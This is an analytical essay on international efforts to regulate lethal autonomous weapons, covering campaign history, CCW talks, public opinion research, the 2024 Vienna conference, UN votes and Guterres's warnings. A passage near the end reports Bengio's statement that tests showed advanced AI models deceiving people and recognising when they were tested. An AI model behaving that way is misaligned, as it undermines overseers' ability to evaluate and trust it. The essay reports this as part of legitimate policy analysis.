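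Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *'Targeting Lethal Weapons'*, doubt that the gatekeepers led the way. Kellenberger had spoken about cyberwarfare and drones first, and he asked his audience to consider that automated weapons might cause fewer civilian casualties. At Human Rights Watch, a memo on the subject had been circulating since October 2011 "with no particular urgency". In March 2012 Article 36, a small new group, became the first to publicly demand a ban, and Human Rights Watch began its own work soon afterwards. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think professional campaigners were competing for a new issue after their campaign against cluster bombs had wound down. Seven of the eight groups on the first steering committee, or their leaders, had worked closely on the landmine campaign.

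The order of events supports their view of Human Rights Watch's timing. But on either account, Sharkey and his colleagues had to wait until experienced disarmament campaigners wanted to take up the issue. The roboticists had favoured regulation, which would have meant long technical arguments about degrees of autonomy. "We don't do arms control", Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen. The campaign instead asked for a complete ban on humanitarian grounds, as its members had done with landmines.

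Diplomats therefore first discussed killer robots as a danger to civilians. Campaigners described only nuclear weapons as a danger to the whole human species. Human Rights Watch's *Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* (2017) describes nuclear arms as the gravest risk to "the survival of the planet" and autonomous weapons as "the number one future threat to civilians".

### Heyns asks for a pause

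Governments first debated killer robots because of Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) asked every state to stop testing, producing, acquiring and using "lethal autonomous robotics" until governments had agreed on a framework. He also wanted a panel of experts to report within a year.

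Heyns urged quick action because vested interests might prevent control of killer robots by the time people understood the risks, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. He compared this to the history of the atomic bomb. He added that an arms race could follow if only some states had the technology. Governments able to build killer robots said they had no plans to use them, but Heyns noted that armies had at first used aeroplanes only for reconnaissance.

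Heyns acknowledged that robots would not kill out of revenge or panic, would not rape, and could hold their fire until someone shot at them. He added that armies might even have a duty to use them if they came to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. But for him the overriding question was whether it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, even enemy soldiers. If it is, no improvement in the technology can make it acceptable. He also feared that machines built to meet the minimum standards of war would never exceed them, whereas soldiers sometimes show mercy. The worst outcomes he described were permanent low-level war and a legal order too weak to restrain it, and he did not suggest that humanity might die out.

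Twenty-four states took part when the Human Rights Council discussed his report on 30 May 2013. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* records that Pakistan wanted a pre-emptive ban, Cuba and Sierra Leone supported a moratorium, and Argentina, speaking for Latin America and the Caribbean, worried about an arms race. Only the United Kingdom rejected the moratorium outright. It considered existing law sufficient. The European Union did too, but still wanted to continue the discussion in an arms-control forum.

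Brazil and France proposed moving the talks to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2013 its 117 parties agreed to hold a meeting of experts in May 2014, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. Two more informal meetings followed, and the Group of Governmental Experts first met in 2017. The change of forum affected the argument, because diplomats in the Human Rights Council had discussed the right to life and who may take a life, while the CCW deals with the laws of war. Any party to the CCW could also block a result.

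### Five arguments

Supporters of new rules made five main arguments in these years. They often made several at once, although each supports a different remedy.

| Argument | What is in danger | Remedy that follows | Is human survival at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can't distinguish civilians from fighters | Civilians | A ban for as long as this is true, or limits on where armies use them | No |
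| Nobody is accountable | Respect for the laws of war | Named people who answer for each use, or a ban if that is impossible | No |
| Killing by algorithm violates dignity | Anyone a machine targets, soldiers included | A ban on targeting people | No |
| Cheap swarms could become weapons of mass destruction | Cities, ethnic or political groups | A ban on production and sale as well as use | Not by themselves |
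| Wars could start or escalate by accident | Peace between states | Human approval and slower reactions | Only if nuclear powers are involved |

The argument about civilians depends on where the weapon is used. Heyns contrasted a machine that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield with one that must tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. He thought the first might be lawful and the second not. This supports restricting the weapons, but it supports a complete ban only if the technology can never improve.

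Accountability is difficult because so many people contribute to an autonomous attack. A commander is liable for a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known it was coming, but he may not understand the software well enough to foresee what the weapon will do. Programmers and manufacturers each build only part of the weapon. Victims would have to sue from abroad, usually without money. Heyns also listed possible solutions, such as assigning responsibility before the weapon is used, or fitting it with recorders and reviewing every killing. If these work, the accountability argument supports setting conditions on how the weapons are used.

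Autonomous weapons could start a war by accident. Suppose two rivals station autonomous boats in a disputed strait. One boat misidentifies a manoeuvre as an attack and fires, the other side's boats fire back within a second, and both governments learn of the battle only when it is over. Heyns pointed out that autonomous systems become less predictable when they meet each other. He also worried that leaders may find it easier to start wars deliberately if they risk no soldiers of their own. Neither danger is existential unless the fighting leads to a nuclear exchange.

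### The open letter and "Slaughterbots"

The comparison with weapons of mass destruction came mainly from computer scientists. *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer 2016) reports that more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed a 2015 open letter warning of a "military AI arms race". The letter was published by the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with catastrophic risks. The signatories expected that if one major power pressed ahead, the others would follow, and that because the weapons need no rare materials, they would become cheap and reach terrorists and warlords. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They also had a professional interest in a ban, since they feared a public backlash against AI in general.

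The institute followed the letter with "Slaughterbots", a short film released in November 2017 during the expert group's first meeting. In the film, a salesman shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the forehead. Unknown attackers later use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who advised on the film, appears at the end to argue for a treaty.

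Russell argues that autonomy would let a few people kill on a very large scale. An attacker who wants to fly 10,000 drones by remote control needs thousands of pilots, any of whom might refuse or leak the plan. If the drones find their own targets, a handful of people can launch them all, and money becomes the main limit. Groups that could never build a nuclear weapon could then kill large numbers of people and choose victims by face, age or uniform. But a swarm does not spread from person to person like a virus. The number of deaths still depends on the number of drones, so even a very large swarm would cause a massacre and not threaten the species. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, objected at the time that armies would develop defences and that governments had little reason to let terrorists buy such weapons in bulk. Even if he was right about terrorists, a government could use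 the drones against its own people.

### Dignity before law?

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists who support a ban, thought the campaign led with the wrong argument. In their 2019 paper, *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, they warned that the argument about danger to civilians may no longer hold once sensors and software improve. They added that it suggests killing soldiers by algorithm is acceptable, and that it invites a compromise allowing armed forces to use the weapons at sea or in other places with few civilians. They wanted the campaign to lead with human dignity, an objection that greater accuracy cannot answer.

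Rosert and Sauer considered three objections to the dignity argument. The first is that dignity is vague. They replied that "civilian" and "proportionality" are vague too, and lawyers use both. That is partly fair, but courts and armies have had decades to work out what those terms mean. The second objection is that a dead soldier is equally dead whoever chose the target. Rosert and Sauer answered that a death without a human decision is arbitrary for the victim, and that a society which no longer feels the burden of killing may lose its humanitarian norms. The point about society is more persuasive, but it is a prediction, and they had recommended dignity because it did not depend on predictions. The third objection is that the CCW deals with the laws of war and not with dignity. They replied that the talks might well move elsewhere.

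A harder problem is that a gunner who shells a square on a map doesn't see his victims as people either. If autonomous drones violate dignity and artillery doesn't, the difference must be how much the person who orders the attack knows about who will die, where and when. The argument is then about human control again. Heyns acknowledged that someone who puts dignity first would have to reject autonomous weapons even if they saved lives on average.

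Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, compared the campaign with the successful ones against landmines and blinding lasers. Landmine campaigners had hospital data, photographs of people who had lost limbs, and an object that anyone can recognise. Opponents of blinding lasers won their ban in 1995, before armies had fielded the weapon, but everyone can imagine going blind. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many weapons, and it has no recognisable shape or characteristic wound. The phrase "killer robots" attracts journalists, but it also makes the problem sound remote, which suits governments that want to wait. In 2020 only 30 CCW parties supported the campaign, and no country had taken the lead as Canada did on landmines.

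They recommended that campaigners emphasise dignity, ask for a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon, and stay in the CCW while challenging its practice of deciding by consensus, which the convention does not strictly require. Campaigners were already moving towards the second recommendation, and had included a duty of human control in their 2019 outline of a treaty. But they disagreed with the third. In *New Report Identifies More Effective Routes to Protecting Civilians, Avoiding Insecurity*, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic joined Human Rights Watch in urging governments to negotiate elsewhere, on the model of earlier humanitarian treaties. Campaigners have not given up that model since, and the clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) offers them ways to adapt it while keeping its principles.

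Rosert and Sauer were more convincing about what a treaty should contain than about how to get one. A government that relies on the consensus rule to block a treaty has a strong reason to defend the rule, and leaving the CCW at least avoids a fight over changing it. But the landmine campaigners who left in 1996 already had broad agreement on a ban and the support of several influential governments.

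### What persuades the public

The evidence doesn't support critics who accuse the campaign of frightening people with science fiction. Carpenter had the polling company YouGov ask 1,000 Americans about leaving lethal decisions to machines, and 55% were opposed, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*. Support for a ban campaign was no different when the question used the words "killer robots", so Carpenter concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

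She and Kevin Young then ran an experiment, which they summarised for the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which well-known science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that the films were fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. Neither the order nor the "killer robots" label made a significant difference across the whole sample. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first.

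With about 500 people in each half of the sample, the survey could have missed a difference of five or six percentage points. Young and Carpenter also could not assign how many science fiction films people had seen, so whatever draws someone to science fiction may also make that person wary of armed robots. Still, their results are evidence against the idea that a frightening name persuades people to oppose these weapons.

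Other ways of presenting the weapons do affect public support. The political scientist Michael Horowitz reported in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that support rose when he described them as more necessary. Governments make this kind of argument when they say they must keep up with a rival.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) is the largest recent study and covers military AI more broadly. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for it in January 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five EU countries (Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland). The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and asked respondents to rate six uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence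 system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

The autonomous defence system came last in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. Rosert and Sauer had expected a visceral public reaction and cited a 2018 poll in which 71% of Germans opposed handing control of weapons to AI. The two results are not strictly comparable, because a system that defends troops on a battlefield sounds milder than AI in charge of weapons generally. But the later survey suggests that much of the opposition depends on the details of the system.

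Respondents' general view of AI was the best predictor of their answers. Support for the six uses together was 0.45 points higher for each additional point of belief that AI benefits society, and 0.17 points higher for each additional point of hawkishness. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions made almost no difference to this overall score (−0.01). It did lower support for the autonomous defence system (standardised effect −0.17), but belief in AI's benefits had an effect about four times as large (0.74).

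Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more willing to let the military use it (0.10 points for each additional point of perceived risk). They had predicted the opposite. The questions about risk covered unemployment, the manipulation of voters, loss of control over people's lives and existential threats to humanity. They suggest that some people want their own army to have a powerful technology because they expect rivals to have it, or that worried respondents consider AI important. Some respondents may also give high ratings to whatever they are asked. A single survey can't separate these explanations or show how a speech would affect anyone's opinion. But the finding gives diplomats little reason to assume that people alarmed about AI will support a treaty.

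### What the talks produced

In August 2018 the expert group drafted ten "possible guiding principles". Rosert and Sauer counted five that were legal in nature and none that mentioned dignity. The CCW parties adopted the list in November 2019, with an eleventh principle on how humans and machines should work together. Under these principles, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should consider the risk that terrorists will acquire the technology, and should avoid describing it as if it were human. The principles are not binding, and they establish human accountability only in general terms, without specifying who is responsible for what. All that remains of the fear of mass destruction is a remark about terrorists and proliferation.

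The ICRC went further in May 2021, after years of caution. It asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It wanted limits on all other autonomous weapons, including on their targets, duration, area of operation and use near civilians, with a human able to step in. Human Rights Watch ran the headline "International Committee of the Red Cross Backs Killer Robot Ban", which was accurate for the two prohibited kinds but omitted the proposed limits on the rest. The ICRC based its objection to targeting people partly on ethics, much as Rosert and Sauer had advised campaigners to do. Its proposal offered governments a compromise between a complete ban and no new law.

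Many of them wanted to start negotiating on something similar at the CCW's review conference that December. A few military powers, including Russia and the United States, would not agree to a mandate for a treaty, and they could block one because the CCW decides by consensus. The conference agreed only that the expert group would meet for ten more days in 2022 and consider proposals. That November, Common Dreams (2022) reported Human Rights Watch's complaint that nearly a decade of discussion had brought "no tangible results".

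Costa Rica then tried a forum in which no major military power had a vote. In February 2023 it invited the governments of Latin America and the Caribbean to Belén, where more than 30 of them agreed on a communiqué calling for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. They wanted prohibitions and regulations, and meaningful human control to prevent the further dehumanisation of war. The Belén Communiqué gave the states that wanted a treaty a common text that nobody in Geneva could veto, though it did not oblige any government to disarm, and most of its supporters had few such weapons to give up. That autumn Austria took the issue to the General Assembly.

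## Austria's 2024 conference and the General Assembly votes

On 22 December 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, proposed by Austria, by 152 votes to 4. It called for little more than a report on governments' views. To build pressure for something stronger, Austria invited governments to a conference in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024, titled "Humanity at the Crossroads". More than 1,000 people took part, including delegates from 144 states, making it the largest meeting on the subject outside the UN up to then. Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a 'Killer Robots' Treaty* (2024) lists the foreign ministers of Albania, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Sierra Leone among the speakers, along with the UN's disarmament chief and the president of the ICRC.

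Governments did not negotiate a final document in Vienna. Alexander Kmentt, Austria's disarmament director, had said beforehand that the chair would write a summary and send it to the UN Secretary-General, according to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* from VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna. Austria could therefore use language that some party would probably have removed in Geneva.

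### What the hosts said was in danger

Alexander Schallenberg, the Austrian foreign minister, opened the conference by declaring the "Oppenheimer moment" of his generation. He warned that autonomous weapons would "soon fill the world's battlefields". Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* quotes his request that states keep "the most profound decision – who lives and who dies" in human hands. He blamed politics for "lagging behind" while technology moved "with racing speed". This complaint about delay doesn't accuse anyone of greed or of seeking an advantage.

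The keynote speaker, Jaan Tallinn, was more pointed. He was an early investor in the AI company DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2015 open letter. The Decoder's *Experts call for swift action against autonomous weapons in "Oppenheimer moment"* reports that he regarded autonomous weapons as an existential threat to humanity and wanted a ban on those that target people. His examples, as quoted by the news site DailyAI, were on a smaller scale. He feared that an error by an autonomous weapon could start a war nobody wanted, and he said better engineering wouldn't solve the problem because weapons able to "perfectly distinguish between humans" would make genocide and targeted killing easier.

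His argument about genocide is the stronger one because it makes accuracy, which defenders of these weapons praise most often, a reason to ban them. But neither example supports the word "existential" in the sense of human extinction, unless the war became nuclear.

Tallinn also came closest to blaming self-interest. "Silicon Valley's incentives might not be aligned with the rest of humanity," he said, according to Fortune (2024). He was criticizing companies, though, and the race argument is mainly about governments. He was encouraging about governments, saying that leaving an arms race took "courage and foresight" and that people had done it before.

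The most sweeping sentence of the conference is in the chair's summary, which Kmentt read out at the end. AFP's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons* (2024) quotes its warning that geopolitical tensions could take a scientific breakthrough down "a very dangerous path for the future of humanity". This could mean extinction or only a worse world to live in, but the rest of the summary points to the milder reading. The chair wrote that letting machines choose targets "profoundly challenges our global social contract and the UN Charter", called the targeting of people a pressing ethical issue, and listed escalation between machines as another concern. Apart from escalation, these are worries about law and dignity. The chair also avoided naming any of the governments in the room by blaming "geopolitical tensions".

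The remedy was a familiar kind of treaty, one that would ban autonomous weapons that armies cannot use lawfully or that are "ethically unacceptable", and regulate the rest. *The Way Forward on Autonomous Weapons after the Vienna Conference*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Austria was ready to start negotiating without the reluctant states.

### How other governments answered

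The United States, Russia, China, Egypt and Pakistan all made statements in Vienna, according to the list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*, found near-universal agreement that using these weapons without lasting human control would violate law and morality. States disagreed about what to do. Most of those present, including Egypt, Pakistan, Brazil, Germany and South Africa, wanted to negotiate a treaty. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia, Canada, Italy and Turkey wanted to keep the subject in the CCW.

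The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* summarises the reasons the Americans had given the previous November, when the committee voted on Austria's draft. The American delegate voted for a report by the Secretary-General but opposed any "parallel process" that might weaken the expert group in Geneva. The United States preferred a voluntary declaration, which accepts that armies can legitimately use such weapons under a responsible chain of command.

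Russia voted against the draft. Its delegate told the committee that autonomous weapons can be more effective than human operators and make fewer mistakes. The delegate also said that existing law does not need adapting and that Russia opposed both a treaty and a moratorium. This account presents the weapons as a way to reduce danger, not as a threat to humanity. China abstained on the draft as a whole and on a paragraph that noted a Human Rights Council resolution on military technology.

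Egypt and Pakistan reached Austria's conclusion without relying on the comparison with atomic weapons. Egypt voted in favour because an algorithm "must not be in full control" of decisions to kill or harm people, and because someone must remain responsible for any use of lethal force. Its argument was about accountability and did not depend on a threat to human survival. Pakistan had been asking for a ban since 2013, eleven years before Oppenheimer was mentioned at the Vienna conference.

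Austria might have lost some of its supporters if it had negotiated with willing governments outside the UN, as Canada did in 1996. Egypt abstained that day on a resolution supporting the landmine treaty, partly because governments had written that treaty outside the UN. Iran, which abstained on the autonomous weapons draft, complained that the text praised a conference from which the organisers had deliberately excluded some UN members.

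### Testing the "Oppenheimer moment"

It is unclear which moment in Oppenheimer's life Schallenberg meant. The comparison is attractive because Oppenheimer first helped to build the bomb and then argued for controlling it. But Schallenberg said that the "preventative window" was closing, which suggests a weapon that doesn't yet exist, and the United States had already used two atomic bombs by the time Oppenheimer helped to write a plan for controlling them. The physicist Leo Szilard would be a better match, because he tried before the war to keep research on nuclear fission secret so that nobody would build a bomb.

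In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025), a political scientist at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and points out that they rely on quite different periods of nuclear history. Most of the works are about advanced AI in general. She left out those that only propose extending existing law to uses such as AI-enabled weapons, so her findings need some care when applied to drones, but they are still the best available guide to where the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons holds.

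Whether autonomous weapons already exist depends on how they are defined. AFP reported during the conference that most were still ideas or prototypes. Two days later, Human Rights Watch noted that some had existed for years, but only for limited tasks and in limited places. A ban on drones that hunt people might still have been preventive.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on destructive power, since one atomic bomb can destroy a city and an autonomous drone does only as much damage as the explosive it carries. Hatz found that authors often justify the comparison by the size of the possible harm, but they are thinking of AI systems that could cause a global catastrophe.

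The materials also differ, since a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, while a drone needs a camera, a motor and a processor that anyone can buy. That is why the consultants of 1946 could propose that a UN authority own the mines. Several authors in Hatz's review suggest that advanced computer chips could be controlled as uranium is, because few companies can make them. Sastry and colleagues, who are among them, note that chips are harder to find because they give off no radiation, and that once someone has released a trained model, others can copy it without the chips that produced it. Even perfect chip controls would mainly affect companies that train very large models, because software that matches a camera image to a stored profile needs far less computing power.

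Verification is another weak point because the forbidden part may be only software, but two of the works Hatz discusses offer fairly hopeful assessments. Baker (2023) argues that if inspectors focused on hardware and started developing the methods now, they could reduce the problem to a size nuclear arms control has handled before. Hickey (2024), drawing on the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles, recommends making permitted and restricted systems easy to tell apart. Engineers would have to build human-controlled drones that an inspector could recognise as such, and this would help only if a software update couldn't turn one kind into the other after the inspection.

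The nuclear comparison fits dual use better, because reactors and bombs share most of their fuel cycle, and the software that guides a delivery drone can also guide an armed one. But the dangerous steps in nuclear work happen at a few large plants, while AI is a general-purpose technology that ordinary companies use everywhere.

In 1946 only one country had the bomb, and its government controlled the research. Many countries can build autonomous weapons, and private companies do much of the work. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is also in the review, think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Austria's treaty avoids that objection because the leading producers would give up the most. But because so many countries can build these weapons, many more governments have to agree, and the leading ones have less to gain. Boudreaux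 and colleagues argue that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and each wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. A similar bargain over drones seems unlikely, because the large powers have little chance of keeping them to themselves.

Several authors in the review add that Hiroshima produced a unified response, whereas governments today disagree about the risks of AI. The quarrel between Baruch and Gromyko suggests that these authors exaggerate the unity after Hiroshima.

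Hatz concludes that a comparison can be useful without being close. It can supply concepts, show what is likely to fail, and make radical proposals respectable, such as international ownership of a dangerous technology. Schallenberg's use of the comparison doesn't quite fit, because he had no radical proposal to defend. He used the most alarming precedent in arms control to ask for an ordinary treaty. The phrase attracted attention, and AFP put it in the first sentence of its report, but it was also a discouraging example for anyone who knew that the atomic talks had failed.

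### Four resolutions

A resolution on autonomous weapons goes through two votes each year. The First Committee votes in the autumn, and the General Assembly's plenary, which has the same member states, usually confirms the result in December.

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Plenary (for, against, abstaining) | What the resolution set in motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | A Secretary-General's report on governments' views |
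| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Consultations in New York in 2025, open to all states |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | A call to finish the draft elements in Geneva |
| 2026 | 163 for | No reported vote by 5 December | Nothing until the plenary adopts it |

Support for Austria's resolutions had little room to grow, and the Vienna conference did not noticeably widen it. Yes votes in the plenary rose from 152 in December 2023 to 166 after the conference, but 26 states did not vote in December 2023, according to the United Nations voting record. The same resolution had won 164 votes in committee seven weeks before that December vote. In each of the six votes with complete figures, between 90% and 93% of the states that took part voted yes.

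Some governments changed their votes. India voted against in 2023 and abstained in 2024. In 2025 it neither voted against nor abstained, so it either voted yes or did not vote. North Korea went from abstaining to voting against. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all voted yes in 2023, but the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists all six among the states that abstained in December 2024. They lie on or near Russia's borders, and Ukraine was fighting a Russian invasion, so they may have wanted to avoid limits on weapons that could help them defend themselves. A year later, only Poland of the six still abstained.

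The most important change was in the American vote. The United States voted yes in 2023 but no in 2025, when Israel and Burundi also joined Russia, Belarus and North Korea in opposition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China abstained, as it had in both previous years. The objection of 2023 does not easily explain the American vote, because the new resolution strengthened the role of the CCW instead of creating a rival to it. The United States may have voted no because the new resolution mentioned "future negotiations", which the earlier text had not.

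The change was also part of a wider pattern. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reports that in 2025 the United States forced votes on texts that had previously passed by consensus and opposed others that it used to support. This continued in 2026, when it cast the only vote against a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms, which had passed without a vote in each of the four previous years, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択* (2026), a Japanese news report. The American vote on autonomous weapons is therefore weak evidence of Washington's views on the danger to humanity or on anything said in Vienna.

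### What reached the adopted texts

The resolutions use none of the strongest language from the Vienna conference. The words "humanity", "survival" and "existential" do not appear in the United Nations resolutions of 2023 and 2025. In 2023 the Assembly expressed concern about "possible negative consequences" for global security and regional and international stability, including the risk of "an emerging arms ...", a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. The Assembly thus included the arms-race argument without saying who was racing or blaming anyone's short-term interests.

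When the First Committee voted on individual paragraphs in 2023, India opposed the one on the arms race, and 13 states abstained. Russia called the whole draft unbalanced, saying it discussed only risks. That was not quite fair, since the preamble also recognises that new technologies "hold great promise for the advancement of human welfare" and could sometimes help to protect civilians. The Assembly kept that sentence in 2025.

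The General Assembly's 2025 preamble adds miscalculation, escalation and worsening humanitarian crises to its list of dangers. These match some of the concerns in the Vienna summary, but Heyns and others had raised accidental escalation more than ten years earlier, so Vienna may not have been the source. The Assembly also noted the Secretary-General's call for negotiations on a legally binding instrument, which is weaker than making the call itself. In the same paragraph, it noted his remark that the work in Geneva was "moving in the right direction".

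Austria had mixed results on procedure. Human Rights Watch had argued that the General Assembly could take up ethics, human rights and proliferation, which the Geneva talks had neglected. The 2024 resolution gave supporters some of what they wanted. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* points out that the New York consultations were the first such talks to include every state, not only the parties to the CCW. The conference may have helped, since Schallenberg and his allies had planned to take its results to the Assembly that September. But the 2023 resolution, which more than 160 states had voted for before Schallenberg's speech, had already put autonomous weapons on the 2024 agenda.

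Many supporters in Vienna had wanted more than consultations. Anthony Aguirre, the director of the Future of Life Institute, called the CCW "a dead end" and wanted the Assembly to negotiate the treaty itself. In 2025 the Assembly instead sent the matter back to the CCW in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* says that year's resolution called on the CCW to complete its work "with a view to future negotiations". By then Brazil, which had supported treaty talks in Vienna, had told the expert group on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate within the CCW. More than 70 states had taken that position by September 2026, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The United States and its allies had largely got the forum they asked for in 2024, although the United States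 was by then voting against the resolutions.

Austria's language had also changed. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, Kmentt (2026) told Asian governments that the biggest threat was "a race to the bottom" that would undermine existing law and ignore the ethics behind it. He was speaking at a regional security meeting, where officials expect drier speeches than at a conference opening. But he also hoped the CCW's review conference would agree that November to negotiate, and a reluctant government has less to dispute in an appeal to protect the laws of war than in a warning about the future of humanity.

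The First Committee voted on the fourth resolution before that conference met. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes in favour, seven more than in the committee's 2025 vote. The plenary voted on 22 December 2023, 2 December 2024 and 1 December 2025, but no 2026 vote had been reported by 5 December. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported on 21 November that governments in Geneva had agreed to talks aimed at regulating the weapons by 2028.

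## Warnings from the United Nations and the Holy See

Austria needs votes for its General Assembly resolutions, so by 2026 its disarmament director had toned down his language. The UN Secretary-General, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and the pope can speak more freely. They claim to speak for people everywhere, and none has drones to give up or an AI company to protect. They also have little power over the outcome. The two UN officials can only urge governments to act. The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, is a party to the CCW and takes part in the Geneva talks like any state, but it is only an observer at the General Assembly and can't vote on Austria's resolutions.

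### Guterres widens his warning

António Guterres made the argument from dignity in 2018, when he told the General Assembly that machines with the power and discretion to take human life would be "morally repugnant". He used the phrase again in his 2024 report, and *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped* (Hale, 2026) reported it in July 2026.

At the Security Council's first debate on AI, on 18 July 2023, Guterres announced that a forthcoming policy brief would call on governments to conclude a treaty by 2026 (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*). The treaty would ban lethal autonomous weapons that no human controls or oversees "and which cannot be used in compliance with" the laws of war. It is unclear whether the second clause describes all such weapons or limits the ban to those that no army could use lawfully,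 which the laws of war already forbid. The news site SpaceWar left the clause out and reported that he wanted a pact to "prohibit lethal autonomous weapons systems" by the end of 2026, a deadline governments will miss however broad the ban.

Guterres spoke more cautiously about AI in general in 2023. He attributed the warning of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks" to the technology's creators rather than calling AI an existential threat himself. He based the UN's role on the Charter's aim of protecting succeeding generations, and called AI the kind of long-term global risk that this aim covers. He also admitted that AI would be harder to govern than nuclear material, because it can cross borders almost without trace, the public already has powerful models, and private companies lead the field.

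Guterres ended by calling for "a race to develop AI for good". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned against the race metaphor, but he used it for a goal that countries can share. Governments racing to find a cure for cancer, which could benefit every country, would have less reason to cut corners on safety than governments racing for a lead that only one of them can hold.

He welcomed calls for a new UN body and named three possible models: the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research. In September 2025, governments launched an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all UN members can discuss rules. These are closest to the climate panel, which has the least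 power of the three models. UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* explains that smaller states wanted such a forum because 118 countries had taken no part in any major initiative on governing AI, while only seven, all of them developed countries, had taken part in every one. Neither body can inspect a company or impose a rule, and the resolution that created them limits both to non-military uses of AI.

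The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In June, the scientific panel had warned that AI might cause "catastrophic harm", either by itself or through human misuse. One of the panel's chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told delegates that tests had shown advanced models deceiving people and recognising when they were being tested. Guterres asked countries to agree on how to test AI systems and who is legally responsible for them. He also proposed a pledge under which companies would run special safety tests before letting children use their products.

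He also raised weapons, although the Dialogue had no mandate to address them. UN News' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that he was concerned about civilian AI chips moving to the battlefield, where it says killer robots "are already the norm". That claim goes well beyond what the UN could confirm. Seven weeks later, a notice from the UN's own information service, listed on the page of UNOG's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*, still referred to "unconfirmed reports" of fully autonomous drones.

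By September 2026 Guterres was calling AI an existential threat himself. In UN News' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), his "three existential threats" are runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality. Inequality can ruin a society but is very unlikely to kill everyone, so he can't have meant human extinction in all three cases. He spent nearly half of his press briefing on AI. He said that voluntary pauses in AI development would fail if only a few countries took part, and that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety". A government that holds back alone also gets the worst result in the arms-race game described earlier.

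Six days later, in his last opening address to the General Assembly, he described the danger differently. *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026) reports that he argued that the main threat was the lack of accountability and oversight, and that power over AI was "highly-concentrated". Inspectors and courts could address these problems even if nobody ever built a system capable of escaping human control.

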